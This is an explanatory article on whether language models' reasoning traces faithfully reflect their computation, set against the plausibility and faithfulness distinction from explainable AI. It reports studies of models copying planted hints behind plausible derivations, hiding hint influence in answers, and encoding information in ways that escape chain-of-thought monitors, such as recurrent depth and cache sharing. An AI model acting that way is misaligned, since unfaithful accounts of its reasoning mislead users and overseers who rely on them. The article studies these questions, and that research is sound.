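# Plausibility and Faithfulness in Explainable AI, Applied to the Reasoning Traces of Language Models

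## Language models, reasoning traces and the question of explanation

A language model is a computer program that continues text. In chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it continues the user's message with a reply. Since late 2024, the leading models have first written a separate text, often much longer than the reply, that works through the problem in more or less ordinary language. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It resembles the working a student shows in an exam, and people tend to read it that way, as a record of how the model got to its answer.

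Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to explain why automated systems produce the outputs they do. Researchers in the field distinguish between how convincing an explanation is to its readers (plausibility) and how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output (faithfulness). They drew this distinction for explanations that are separate from the computation they explain. A reasoning trace is part of the computation, because the model uses it to produce later output, so it is unclear how much of the older framework still applies.

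### Tokens and forward passes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A number such as 408 may be one token or several, depending on the model. The model is a neural network, a very long series of arithmetic operations whose numerical settings, called weights, were fixed during training. Each run of the network over all the text so far, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program running the model picks one of these tokens, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end of the text. It then runs the network again to get the next token, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 forward passes.

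*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model generates a trace and an answer by this same procedure; the trace is the part that comes first. According to *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026), each new token joins the history that later forward passes take as their input, so the network can build on what it wrote earlier. It can also not use that earlier text, or write something wrong and still finish with the right answer. Much of the argument about traces is about which of these happened in a given case.

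### Traces from a prompt and traces from training

The first reasoning traces came from prompting ordinary language models that had no special training for the purpose. In 2021 and 2022, researchers found that a few worked examples, or just the instruction "let's think step by step", led these models to write out intermediate steps, and that their answers improved.

A reasoning model writes a trace without being asked. Its developers have usually trained it with outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a checker grades only the final answer and not the steps, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The resulting traces can be very long. OpenAI tells programmers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

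This difference in origin affects how far a reader should trust the trace. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that a prompted trace is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the model's other outputs, while a reasoning model's trace is under much less. Training shapes the reasoning model's trace only through the answer it leads to, roughly as it shapes the numbers inside the network, so the trace may contain things that training would penalise in an answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

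That is a reason to expect some candour from trained traces, but only a weak reason to expect accuracy, since the reward doesn't require the trace to describe anything. An attempt that reaches the right answer through muddled or irrelevant text receives the same reward as one that sets out every step. The experiments in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) support this. Rewarding only the outcome could make answers more accurate without ensuring that the model used its written reasoning to reach them, or that the reasoning was sufficient to derive them.

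The distinction between the two kinds of trace is also imprecise, because some developers do reward particular features of the trace, such as brevity or valid steps. Korbak and colleagues note that even without such rewards, training the answer to please people can change the trace as a side effect, since the same weights may produce both texts. If human raters see the trace while they judge the answer, their preferences about traces can also influence later training.

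### Three texts that look alike

Someone who asks a reasoning model a question may see three texts that look like reasoning: the trace, the explanation in the final answer, and a summary of the trace.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for programmers who use the company's Claude models, includes an example of a summary that most readers would mistake for the model's reasoning trace. The user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the response has two blocks. The first, labelled as thinking, contains a few terse lines of division with remainders, ending in the result 21. The second gives the answer and explains the Euclidean algorithm to the user. The first block is the summary, which a different model writes, and no setting returns the raw trace. On recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, the summary is also hidden unless the programmer asks for it.

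Other large developers do much the same. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning tokens and offers a summary on request. Google describes the thought summaries of its Gemini models as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". Raw traces are easier to get from developers who publish their models' weights. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveys providers and lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as showing raw traces in full in March 2026.

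So a summary may misreport the trace, and the trace may itself misreport the model's computation. This affects research as well as ordinary use. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports on about a thousand traces that researchers read and classified, and warns that some providers supplied only a paraphrase of a hidden trace.

The model writes the explanation in its final answer after the trace and for the user, and training has graded the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how much this explanation can differ from the trace. He gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint towards one option, then searched for keywords that acknowledged the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only about 28.6% of answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it in the answer. The difference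 could also arise simply because an answer is usually much shorter than a trace and leaves out a great deal. Either way, a person who read only the answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements.

If a user asks "how did you get that?" after the answer is complete, the reply is a post-hoc explanation and cannot have influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal computation of an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. The network combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked for its method, the model described the standard school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

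### Is the trace an account of how the model reached the answer?

A post-hoc reply clearly comes after the answer it explains. A reasoning trace is harder to classify because it comes before the answer and feeds into the forward passes that generate it, but this does not guarantee that the trace shows how the answer came about.

Many researchers already treat the reasoning trace as a true account of the model's internal computation. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods, dating from April 2024 to June 2025, and used a language model to sort them by what they claimed. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or a safety argument depended on the trace being accurate in this sense. The share was 40% among the 35 papers on medicine. If traces are often inaccurate, those arguments lack a premise they need.

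Levy and colleagues hold that the trace is an important part of the process and that a reader can sometimes follow it as a series of steps leading logically to the answer, but that it is still not a faithful explanation of the computation. Korbak and colleagues agree that traces are incomplete, but they are more hopeful about what a reader can learn from them. They argue that on a hard enough task the model has to pass some of its reasoning through the written text, and that by default people can understand what it writes there.

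### One multiplication, four hidden processes

A small invented example makes the possibilities easier to keep apart. A user asks a reasoning model for 17 × 24 and adds "a friend says 408". The model writes this trace:

17 × 20 = 340
17 × 4 = 68
340 + 68 = 408

It then answers 408, which is correct. At least four different processes could lie behind these same three lines.

In case A the model computes through the written steps. Some forward passes work out 340 and write it down, others do the same for 68, and the passes that write the total take both numbers from the text and add them. The trace serves as working memory, as Korbak and colleagues say it must on sufficiently difficult tasks. A large current model can probably work out 17 × 24 without writing anything down, so this task probably doesn't require case A.

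In Case B, the network recalls 408 from the question alone, before it writes any of the trace, and then writes steps that lead to that answer. Barez and colleagues describe a trace for the square root of 144 from which experimenters deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12"; the model still answered 12. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested for this pattern on a larger scale by cutting traces off after each sentence, making the model answer immediately, and recording whether its answer ever changed between cuts. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. These averages include tasks such as choosing a software tool, where the answer hardly ever changed, so they are weak evidence about multiplication in particular. Some of the failures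 described in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* are closer to the example, because the model stated a number in its trace before it had begun counting and then endorsed that number.

In case C the model copies the friend's answer and writes steps to make it look calculated. It might even work backwards, subtracting 340 from the 408 in the prompt and writing the difference, 68, as if it had come from 17 × 4. Barez and colleagues report a very similar finding by Lindsey and colleagues, whose prompt posed a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, and an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach that answer.

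The friend in the multiplication example is right, which matters for case C. If the friend had said 418, a model that copied the number would have needed a false line somewhere to reach it, and a careful reader could have caught that line. Barez and colleagues give a similar illustration, in which a model adds the sides of a triangle measuring 5, 12 and 13 cm and copies a planted total of 32 cm instead of the correct 30. When the hint is correct, every line of the trace is true, so a reader can't tell from the trace that the model copied the answer.

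In case D, the model does use the written numbers, but they mean something different in its computation than they do to a reader. Suppose the network splits 24 into 21 and 3 but writes these as 20 and 4. The partial products are then 357 and 51. It subtracts 17 from the first and writes 340, and adds 17 to the second and writes 68. To get the total, it undoes both shifts and adds 357 to 51. The result is 408, and the text is the same as before. Levy and colleagues build a similar example from the Catalan numbers, a sequence in combinatorics that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Their imaginary program writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead, subtracts ten from each entry before computing with it, and gets every term right.

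Both codes are contrived, and there is a fair argument that real models have little need for such codes, because learning from enormous amounts of human writing before any reinforcement learning gives them a strong habit of using words and numbers as people do. Korbak and colleagues rely on this habit, and Levy and colleagues allow that it may exist. Still, a trace can be useful to a model without making sense to a reader. *Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on entirely correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones and still reached correct solutions, and that models trained on corrupted traces did better on unfamiliar problems. These results make it risky to assume that a trace helps because of what it means in English, though neither shows that a model used a hidden code.

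A real model may fit more than one case at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku combined lookup and calculation even on a sum as easy as 36 + 59, and a model faced with 17 × 24 could recall the product, calculate it in the reasoning trace and also rely on the friend's number.

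## Plausibility and faithfulness as explainable AI defined them

The three lines of working for 17 × 24 are equally convincing, or plausible, in all four cases because the text is the same. They are a more or less faithful account of the calculation only in case A, where the model computes through the written steps. The usual reference for this distinction is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a short opinion piece from natural language processing (NLP). Jacovi and Goldberg take faithfulness to mean accuracy about the model's "true reasoning process".

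Earlier researchers had called plausibility "persuasiveness", and had called faithfulness, or something close to it, "fidelity", "accountability", "trustworthiness" or "descriptive accuracy". Jacovi and Goldberg trace "faithful" in this sense to a 1985 paper by Harrington and colleagues. They complain that most authors never named the property they wanted, and that some confused plausibility with faithfulness.

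Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility with two extreme cases. A printout of every weight in the network would be perfectly faithful, but it would convince nobody and might not explain anything. Alternatively, a researcher could ask readers how they would have decided, then present those reasons to them as the model's. The readers would find this explanation perfectly plausible, but it would have nothing to do with the model. Plausibility also depends on the audience, since a diagram that satisfies a developer may mean nothing to a member of the public.

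When an explanation is implausible, a reader cannot tell whether the program relied on the wrong things or the explanation is wrong. Suppose a heat-map, which is a copy of a text with the supposedly important words shaded, indicates that a program judged a film review by the words "the" and "a". The program may really have relied on those words because of some quirk in its training data, or it may have relied on sensible words and the heat-map is wrong.

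### Why human judgement measures only plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The judge assumes the explanation describes the program's actual reasoning, and the explanation has legal consequences. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, presumably because an unconvincing one would at least make the judge wary.

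An unfaithful explanation can still improve users' decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system whose heat-map shades random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People trust the outputs with the more sensible shading, so they make better decisions with the heat-map than without it, even though the shading has nothing to do with how the system reached its output. The improvement shows only that plausible explanations tend to accompany correct outputs.

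Their guidelines follow from cases like this. Researchers should state which property a test measures, and they should not test faithfulness by asking people's opinions of the explanation. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation, so human judgement measures plausibility. For similar reasons, nobody can collect a set of correct explanations to compare against. The test shouldn't use the correct answers to the task either, since a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, and comparing with correct answers favours explanations of what the model should have done. Better performance by users isn't evidence of faithfulness, and a model whose designers call it interpretable has to pass the same tests as any other.

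The argument about human judgement is slightly too strong. Lindsey and colleagues could tell that Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the one was wrong because they had traced the addition inside the network. Readers who are asked only whether an account sounds right have no such independent evidence about the computation to compare it with.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

The definition of faithfulness is far from complete, because nobody has established what a network's reasoning process is or when two such processes are the same. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers had therefore devised their own tests, which rested on three assumptions.

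The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If this is true, an explanation method that gives different explanations for two models with identical predictions must be unfaithful. A tester can train a second model to imitate the first, apply the method to both and look for a mismatch. Some explanations can make predictions themselves, such as a list of if-then rules meant to describe a network. Under the same assumption, these are unfaithful wherever they disagree with the network. If an explanation can't make predictions, a tester can check whether people can predict the model's output from the input and the explanation.

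Lyu and colleagues reject the model assumption. Sorting algorithms work in very different ways but all return the same list, and it would be odd to demand the same explanation for all of them. Similarly, a model that recalls products and a model that calculates them could give the same answer to every question, and a faithful explanation should show the difference. Lyu and colleagues also warn that an explanation can help people predict the output simply by stating it, as the trace for 17 × 24 does in its last line, which ends in 408.

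The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two inputs that are nearly alike and get the same output. Kindermans and colleagues, for example, proposed adding a constant to the inputs and checking whether the explanation changed while the decision stayed the same. This test is difficult to apply to text, because words don't vary by small amounts.

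The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. A heat-map needs something like this to be faithful, because it scores each word separately. To test a heat-map, researchers delete the highest-scoring words and expect the model's decision to change, or delete the lowest-scoring words and expect it to stay the same. Jacovi and Goldberg are careful not to endorse the assumption, and it fails for phrases such as "not good", where the effect of each word depends on the other.

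Tests based on these assumptions can refute a method much more easily than they can confirm it. A single pair of inputs can show that a method violates the prediction assumption, but proving that it never does would require checking a huge number of inputs, perhaps all of them. By 2020 researchers had refuted one method after another this way, and Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue. An explanation leaves out part of the process it approximates, so the two will differ on some inputs, and a determined tester will find one. Every method therefore fails a yes-or-no standard, including any that are good enough to use.

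Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed judging faithfulness by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some inputs but not others. They left other researchers to work out how to measure this. Four years later, Lyu and colleagues still found no agreed formal definition and often inconsistent results across tests.

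### The dispute over attention

The distinction had already mattered in a 2019 dispute about attention. An attention mechanism gives each word in a text a weight before the network combines its internal representations of the words. The weights add up to 1 and are easy to display as a heat map, and many researchers had presented them as evidence of which words were responsible for a prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes without that word. On a large set of film reviews the correlation was about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They could also change the weights drastically without changing the prediction. For one negative review, the network had put a large weight on "waste" and given a score of 0.01, where scores near 0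 mean negative. Jain and Wallace found other weights that favoured "was" and again gave 0.01, so the two sets of weights can't both show which word was responsible for the score.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no trained model had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text and left the rest of the network unchanged. An average film review gave them 179 weights to adjust to reproduce a single score, so their success was unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to match the original's predictions across a dataset while attending to different words. They found such models, but the weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training failed to produce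 different weights on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could provide an explanation without providing the only one. They concluded that whether attention is explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Earlier work that offered attention weights as plausible explanations was still valid, but anyone who treated the weights as the only true explanation of a prediction had reason to be cautious.

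### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Deleting words also gives a way to put numbers on faithfulness. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for explanations that consist of words selected from the input, which researchers call a rationale. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer when it has the full input x, and r for the selected words. Then:

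comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a program gives a probability of 0.90 that a film review is negative, and the rationale is the phrase "a waste of time". Without the phrase, the probability falls to 0.30. With only the phrase, it is 0.80. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that the prediction depended heavily on the selected words. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means that those words are nearly enough for the prediction by themselves. Both scores can be negative. A comprehensiveness of −0.05 would mean that the model became more confident in its prediction without the words that supposedly explained it.

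A rationale that consisted of the whole review would have a perfect sufficiency of 0, so a fair comparison has to control for length. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues suggest taking only as many top-scoring words as people marked on average. Redundancy can also distort the scores. If the review also contains the word "dreadful", the probability may stay near 0.90 without "a waste of time". Comprehensiveness would then be close to 0 even if the model did use that phrase. Lyu and colleagues add that a text with words missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's confidence may fall for that reason alone.

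DeYoung and colleagues also measured how well rationales agreed with passages that people had marked as evidence, and treated this agreement as a measure of plausibility only. They compared attention with LIME, a method that estimates the importance of words by altering the input many times and recording the outputs. On film reviews, attention agreed better with the human markings (0.417 to LIME's 0.280), but its comprehensiveness was lower (0.129 to LIME's 0.187), so by that measure it was a worse guide to what the prediction depended on.

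### What the framework takes for granted

Plausibility and faithfulness suit a program that reads a review and returns one label. The explanation is separate from the decision, so changing the heat-map does not change the label. The program makes only one decision to explain, and a tester has only one probability to measure. The explanation also has an intended reader, because plausibility depends on convincing someone.

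A reasoning trace fits this picture badly. In the multiplication example, an accurate account of how the model got 340 may not explain how it got 408. A tester who deletes the line "17 × 4 = 68" removes part of both the supposed explanation and the model's input. Goldberg, in later work with Levy and colleagues, treats reasoning tokens as the stored state of a computation. Outcome-based reinforcement learning also does not require that any reader be able to follow the trace.

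### Rationales that feed the prediction

Some work in explainable AI had already used explanations that come before a prediction and feed into it. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) built a system of two networks. One selects words from a review, and the other predicts a rating from those words alone. The training data didn't indicate which words to select. Lei and colleagues trained the networks together to predict accurately from few words, preferably in unbroken phrases. For a beer whose look got five stars, the system should ideally select "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". When it predicted appearance ratings, about 96% of the words it selected came from sentences that people had labelled as about appearance.

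In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) trained the selector and the predictor separately and argued that the resulting explanations are faithful by construction. The selector can use any measure of importance, even unfaithful attention weights. The predictor receives only the selected snippet, so no other words can have informed its prediction. To test plausibility, they asked people to rate how readable the snippets were and to classify texts from them. DeYoung and colleagues also regarded such systems as inherently faithful, and reported only their agreement with human markings.

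A reasoning model has no such guarantee, because the forward passes that produce its answer take the question as input along with the trace. In the multiplication example, the input still includes "17 × 24" and the friend's 408.

Even where the guarantee holds, it covers less than it seems to. Later that year, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) pointed out in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that the selector sees the whole text, so it can reach an answer itself and then select words that will make the predictor give the same answer. Their invented example is the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review in the training data than "disappointed", and that the selector has also learned to imitate human highlighting. People avoid giving a country as their reason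 for a bad review. So the selector reaches a negative verdict from "Iran" but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which also returns a negative verdict.

The word "disappointed" caused the predictor's output, but it is a misleading explanation of the system's decision. If the film had been about Hawaii, the prediction would have been positive. Something similar could happen in case C of the multiplication example, where the model copies the friend's answer. The later forward passes may use the written 340 and 68, even though the model chose those numbers to fit the friend's 408.

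Jacovi and Goldberg also describe "Trojan explanations", which carry information in a way that readers wouldn't expect. A selector could highlight words near the beginning of a text for one answer and near the end for another, and the predictor could use the position of the highlights and ignore the words. Case D, where the model writes 340 and 68 but computes with 357 and 51, would be a Trojan explanation.

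To see whether this could happen in real systems, they trained another network to infer a system's decision from the pattern of highlighting, without the words. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it was right about 69% of the time for Lei and colleagues' system and 54% for Jain and colleagues' system. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this result doesn't prove that the predictor used the pattern. The pattern could also be related to the decision for an innocent reason, such as reviewers putting praise and complaints in different places. But the predictor could have used the pattern, and the system would still have counted as faithful by construction.

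Jacovi and Goldberg draw on psychology for their diagnosis. When people explain behaviour, they identify its causes and also attribute intentions to whoever is behaving. Someone who sees a highlighted phrase may suppose that the system summarised the text and then decided, or that it decided and then looked for evidence. A system that selects words and then predicts guarantees neither, because it may have made a hidden prediction before selecting. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore keep "faithful" for an accurate account of the causal steps, and add a requirement that the steps work as people will suppose they do. They call the combination "aligned faithfulness".

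A more plausible explanation wouldn't solve the problem, since "disappointed" is already perfectly plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision. They consider persuading people that the decision was right a different goal, and an ethically doubtful one when the decision was wrong.

Their own solution changes the order. A network first predicts from the full text, a selector then picks out supporting words, and a final check confirms that the network makes the same prediction from those words alone. The words are evidence for a decision already made, so they can't have influenced it. This avoids the hidden prediction, but only by making the rationale a post-hoc explanation. A reasoning model couldn't use this order without losing the benefit of writing its trace first.

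Systems that write a rationale in their own words come closer to reasoning traces. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) tested pairs of small language models on commonsense questions. One question was what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the options were "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". In each pair, one model wrote a rationale from the question, and the other used the rationale to choose among the options without being given the question.

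This worked badly. To write a rationale that supports "have fun", the first model has to predict that answer at least implicitly, but it had never been trained on the answers. On one set of questions, its rationales led the second model to the right answer 53% of the time, compared with 85% for rationales written by people. A model given the question along with the human rationales got 90% right, so even those rationales left something out. Withholding the question makes such a system faithful by construction, but it also removes information the task requires.

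Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore turned to single models that produce an answer and a rationale together. These performed better but didn't guarantee that the rationale was related to the answer. They found that noise tended to affect the answer and the rationale in similar ways, and that similar input words mattered to both. They regard such a connection as necessary for faithfulness, but it doesn't prove that a rationale is faithful.

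### The distinction reaches language models' self-explanations

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) applies the distinction to large language models that explain their own answers. It discusses chains of thought, lists of important input words, and statements about how a different input would have changed the answer. It defines a plausible explanation as one that is coherent with human reasoning and understanding, and takes its definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg.

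Agarwal and colleagues argue that training favours plausibility. Language models learn from trillions of tokens of human writing, so their explanations resemble human explanations by default. Further training rewards responses that seem coherent to human raters, who don't check them against the model's computation. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test this argument experimentally. It is convincing for the chatbots of the time, such as GPT-3.5, which supplied their examples. It is weaker for a reasoning model's trace, which Korbak and colleagues expect to be under less pressure to please.

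Agarwal and colleagues give the invented example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation cites the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level, which reassures the doctor, but its prediction depends on the day of the week of the appointment. The doctor needs a faithful explanation, even if it is implausible. When a student asks for the value of 5!, the model may have memorised the answer, but 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 is more useful to the student than a faithful report of that. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the application should determine which property matters more, and that medicine, finance and law require faithfulness.

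Agarwal and colleagues found no agreed way to measure faithfulness. In some of the tests they review, researchers cut a chain of thought short or insert mistakes into it, and take an unchanged answer as a sign that the model reached its answer independently of the text. These tests make sense only because a chain of thought can influence the answer that follows. A heat-map is made after the prediction it explains, so editing it can't change that prediction. Yet Agarwal and colleagues define faithfulness the same way for a chain of thought as for a list of important words, and don't explain how to apply the definition to a text that may be part of the reasoning it is supposed to represent.

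## How written tokens enter later computation

Each token of a trace becomes input to every later forward pass, and Levy and colleagues express this as a formula. S₀ is the user's question, and M is the network together with the rule for picking a token. M takes the whole text so far and returns one token, and ⊕ means adding that token to the end:

S₀ = the user's question

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Levy and colleagues account for the randomness in picking a token by treating the random seed as part of M's input. In the multiplication example, S₀ contains "17 × 24" and the friend's 408. The first pass returns "17" and the next returns "×". Once the first line is complete, every later pass has 340 in its input, whether or not that pass uses it.

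In one analogy, the model is a person in a room with a problem written on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they came in. In each interval, which stands for the limited computation in one forward pass, they can read the board, think, and add one word. Writing down partial results would help them, but they might do several sums in their head and write only the last result, or use abbreviations no one else understands, so a visitor could easily misread the board.

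Levy and colleagues therefore describe the trace as a state, which holds what a program needs to continue, rather than a log, which records what the program has done. Many different computations can produce the same state.

### The key-value cache

The software that runs a language model does keep something besides the text from one pass to the next, which seems to contradict the whiteboard analogy. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a list of numbers (a vector) and update these vectors in a series of layers. Within each layer, attention lets a token's vector draw on the vectors of earlier tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, write this step for token i roughly as follows:

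weights = softmax(qᵢ·k₁, …, qᵢ·kᵢ)

output = W(weight₁v₁ + … + weightᵢvᵢ)

The network computes a query q, a key k and a value v from each token's vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The network then adds up the values using these weights, so tokens whose keys match the query well contribute most, and multiplies the sum by a fixed matrix W.

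*Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) explains that generating a new token requires the keys and values of all previous tokens. The software stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them each time.

The network could recompute everything in the cache from the text, because a token's keys and values depend only on that token, the tokens before it and the network's fixed weights. If an engineer deleted the cache and ran the network over the same text, it would produce the same keys and values, apart from rounding differences, but this would take longer than using the cache. The analogy therefore still holds if the person at the whiteboard forgets everything but has exactly the same thoughts on rereading each word.

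The cached vectors can hold far more information than the words do. In case B, the network recalls 408 while processing the question. It may represent that number in the vectors for "24", and the passes that write the trace can then retrieve it through attention, even though 408 doesn't appear in the trace until the last line. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) reports that, on mathematics and theorem problems, the cached values of two small open models provided a good signal of which reasoning attempts were correct. Some of that signal may reflect the words themselves, so the result doesn't establish how much of the cached information is missing from the text.

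*Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) separates the effect of a trace's words from the effect of the vectors stored for them. It replays one fixed trace with several compressed caches, which save space by discarding or merging some of the keys and values. Because the words stay the same, any difference in the answers must come from the stored vectors. Compression also means that the cache and the text are no longer equivalent, because the model may have lost access to a line that a reader can still see.

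### Why long chains of steps need written tokens

Although later passes can read so much from the cache, a model may still need to write something meaningful because information can move through a transformer only in certain directions. Korbak and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that has a column for each token and a row for each layer. Information moves up a column as the layers process a token, and attention carries it right, to later tokens. But attention in layer 10 uses what layer 9 produced for the earlier tokens, so each move to the right also goes up a layer. Information can move back down only when the network picks a token at the top and that token enters the next column at the bottom.

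A network with 60 layers can therefore do at most 60 layers' worth of sequential work before an intermediate result has to pass through a written token. It can do many calculations in parallel, so for 17 × 24 it could calculate 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 at the same time, and only the addition would have to wait. But a computer program in which each instruction uses the result of the previous one has to be run in order, so a long enough program would require written tokens.

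Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the computation into elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the operations in the longest chain that doesn't pass through anything they count as readable, including written tokens. Adding up n numbers takes a chain of only about log₂ n operations, because different pairs can be added at the same time.

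For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the calculated upper bound is 4370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the length adds only 8 operations to the bound, which is 4,490 at the model's maximum length. For the 27B version, which has about 27 times as many weights, the bound is 11,662. These figures count arithmetic operations, and a single step of an argument may require a great many of them.

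In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) use a similar measure and point out that a model that reasons in text has the same hidden depth over a whole run as in one pass at maximum length. Among open models, this depth has mostly followed the number of layers and grown slowly.

Other architectures weaken the argument or defeat it. Some experimental models feed the final vector of one pass directly into the next in place of a token, which carries information from the last layer back to the first in a form nobody can read. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for each token, which increases the depth of a pass. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI had used looping in part of its Astra model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,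 responded that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's (quoted by Sheffield and colleagues).

Limiting the number of loops per token may not limit hidden depth. In the LessWrong post *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, MBaert (2026) considers a model with ten loops per token and cache space for only five. The sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored, so the first loop for the next token reads the sixth loop's result instead. Information from a later loop has then reached an earlier one without passing through a written token. This can repeat at every token, so hidden depth grows with the length of the text, even if the text is filler. A published research model has this kind of cache, but the post has no direct evidence that Astra does.

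### What the theorems prove

Theorists have worked out how much a trace adds to an ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, relate the problems it can solve to the number of tokens it writes before answering, where n is the length of the input:

| Tokens written first | Problems the transformer can solve |
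|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
| About n | All regular languages, but nothing beyond context-sensitive languages |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

TC⁰ contains the problems that logic circuits with majority-vote gates can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading from left to right. Context-sensitive languages are a much larger class. P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a manageable problem.

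The first row comes from earlier work. The positive results in the last two rows follow from a proof that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the trace has no length limit.

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems assume that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The positive results also assume that attention divides its weight equally among the tokens it selects, that a token cannot attend to itself, and that each layer can normalise chosen parts of a vector (projected pre-norm). The limits on what a transformer can do hold with or without these three assumptions. The claim that a trace of about n tokens adds computational power also depends on the widely believed conjecture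 that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹.

Li and colleagues assume that precision stays constant however long the input is, as it does in practice. Without a trace, such a transformer is limited to AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates, so it can't determine whether a long enough string of bits has an odd number of 1s. With T written tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve, if its vectors grow with log n and its weights can differ for each input length n.

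In the proof, the transformer writes one token per gate. Information attached to each position specifies the next gate and the two earlier results it needs. Attention fetches those results, the rest of the layer computes the gate's output, and the transformer writes that output as a token. The output is then available at the first layer, so the earlier computation no longer counts against the depth limit.

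Very short traces don't help in this setting. A trace of log n tokens has so few possible versions that a shallow circuit could check them all in parallel and keep the one whose tokens all match the transformer's output.

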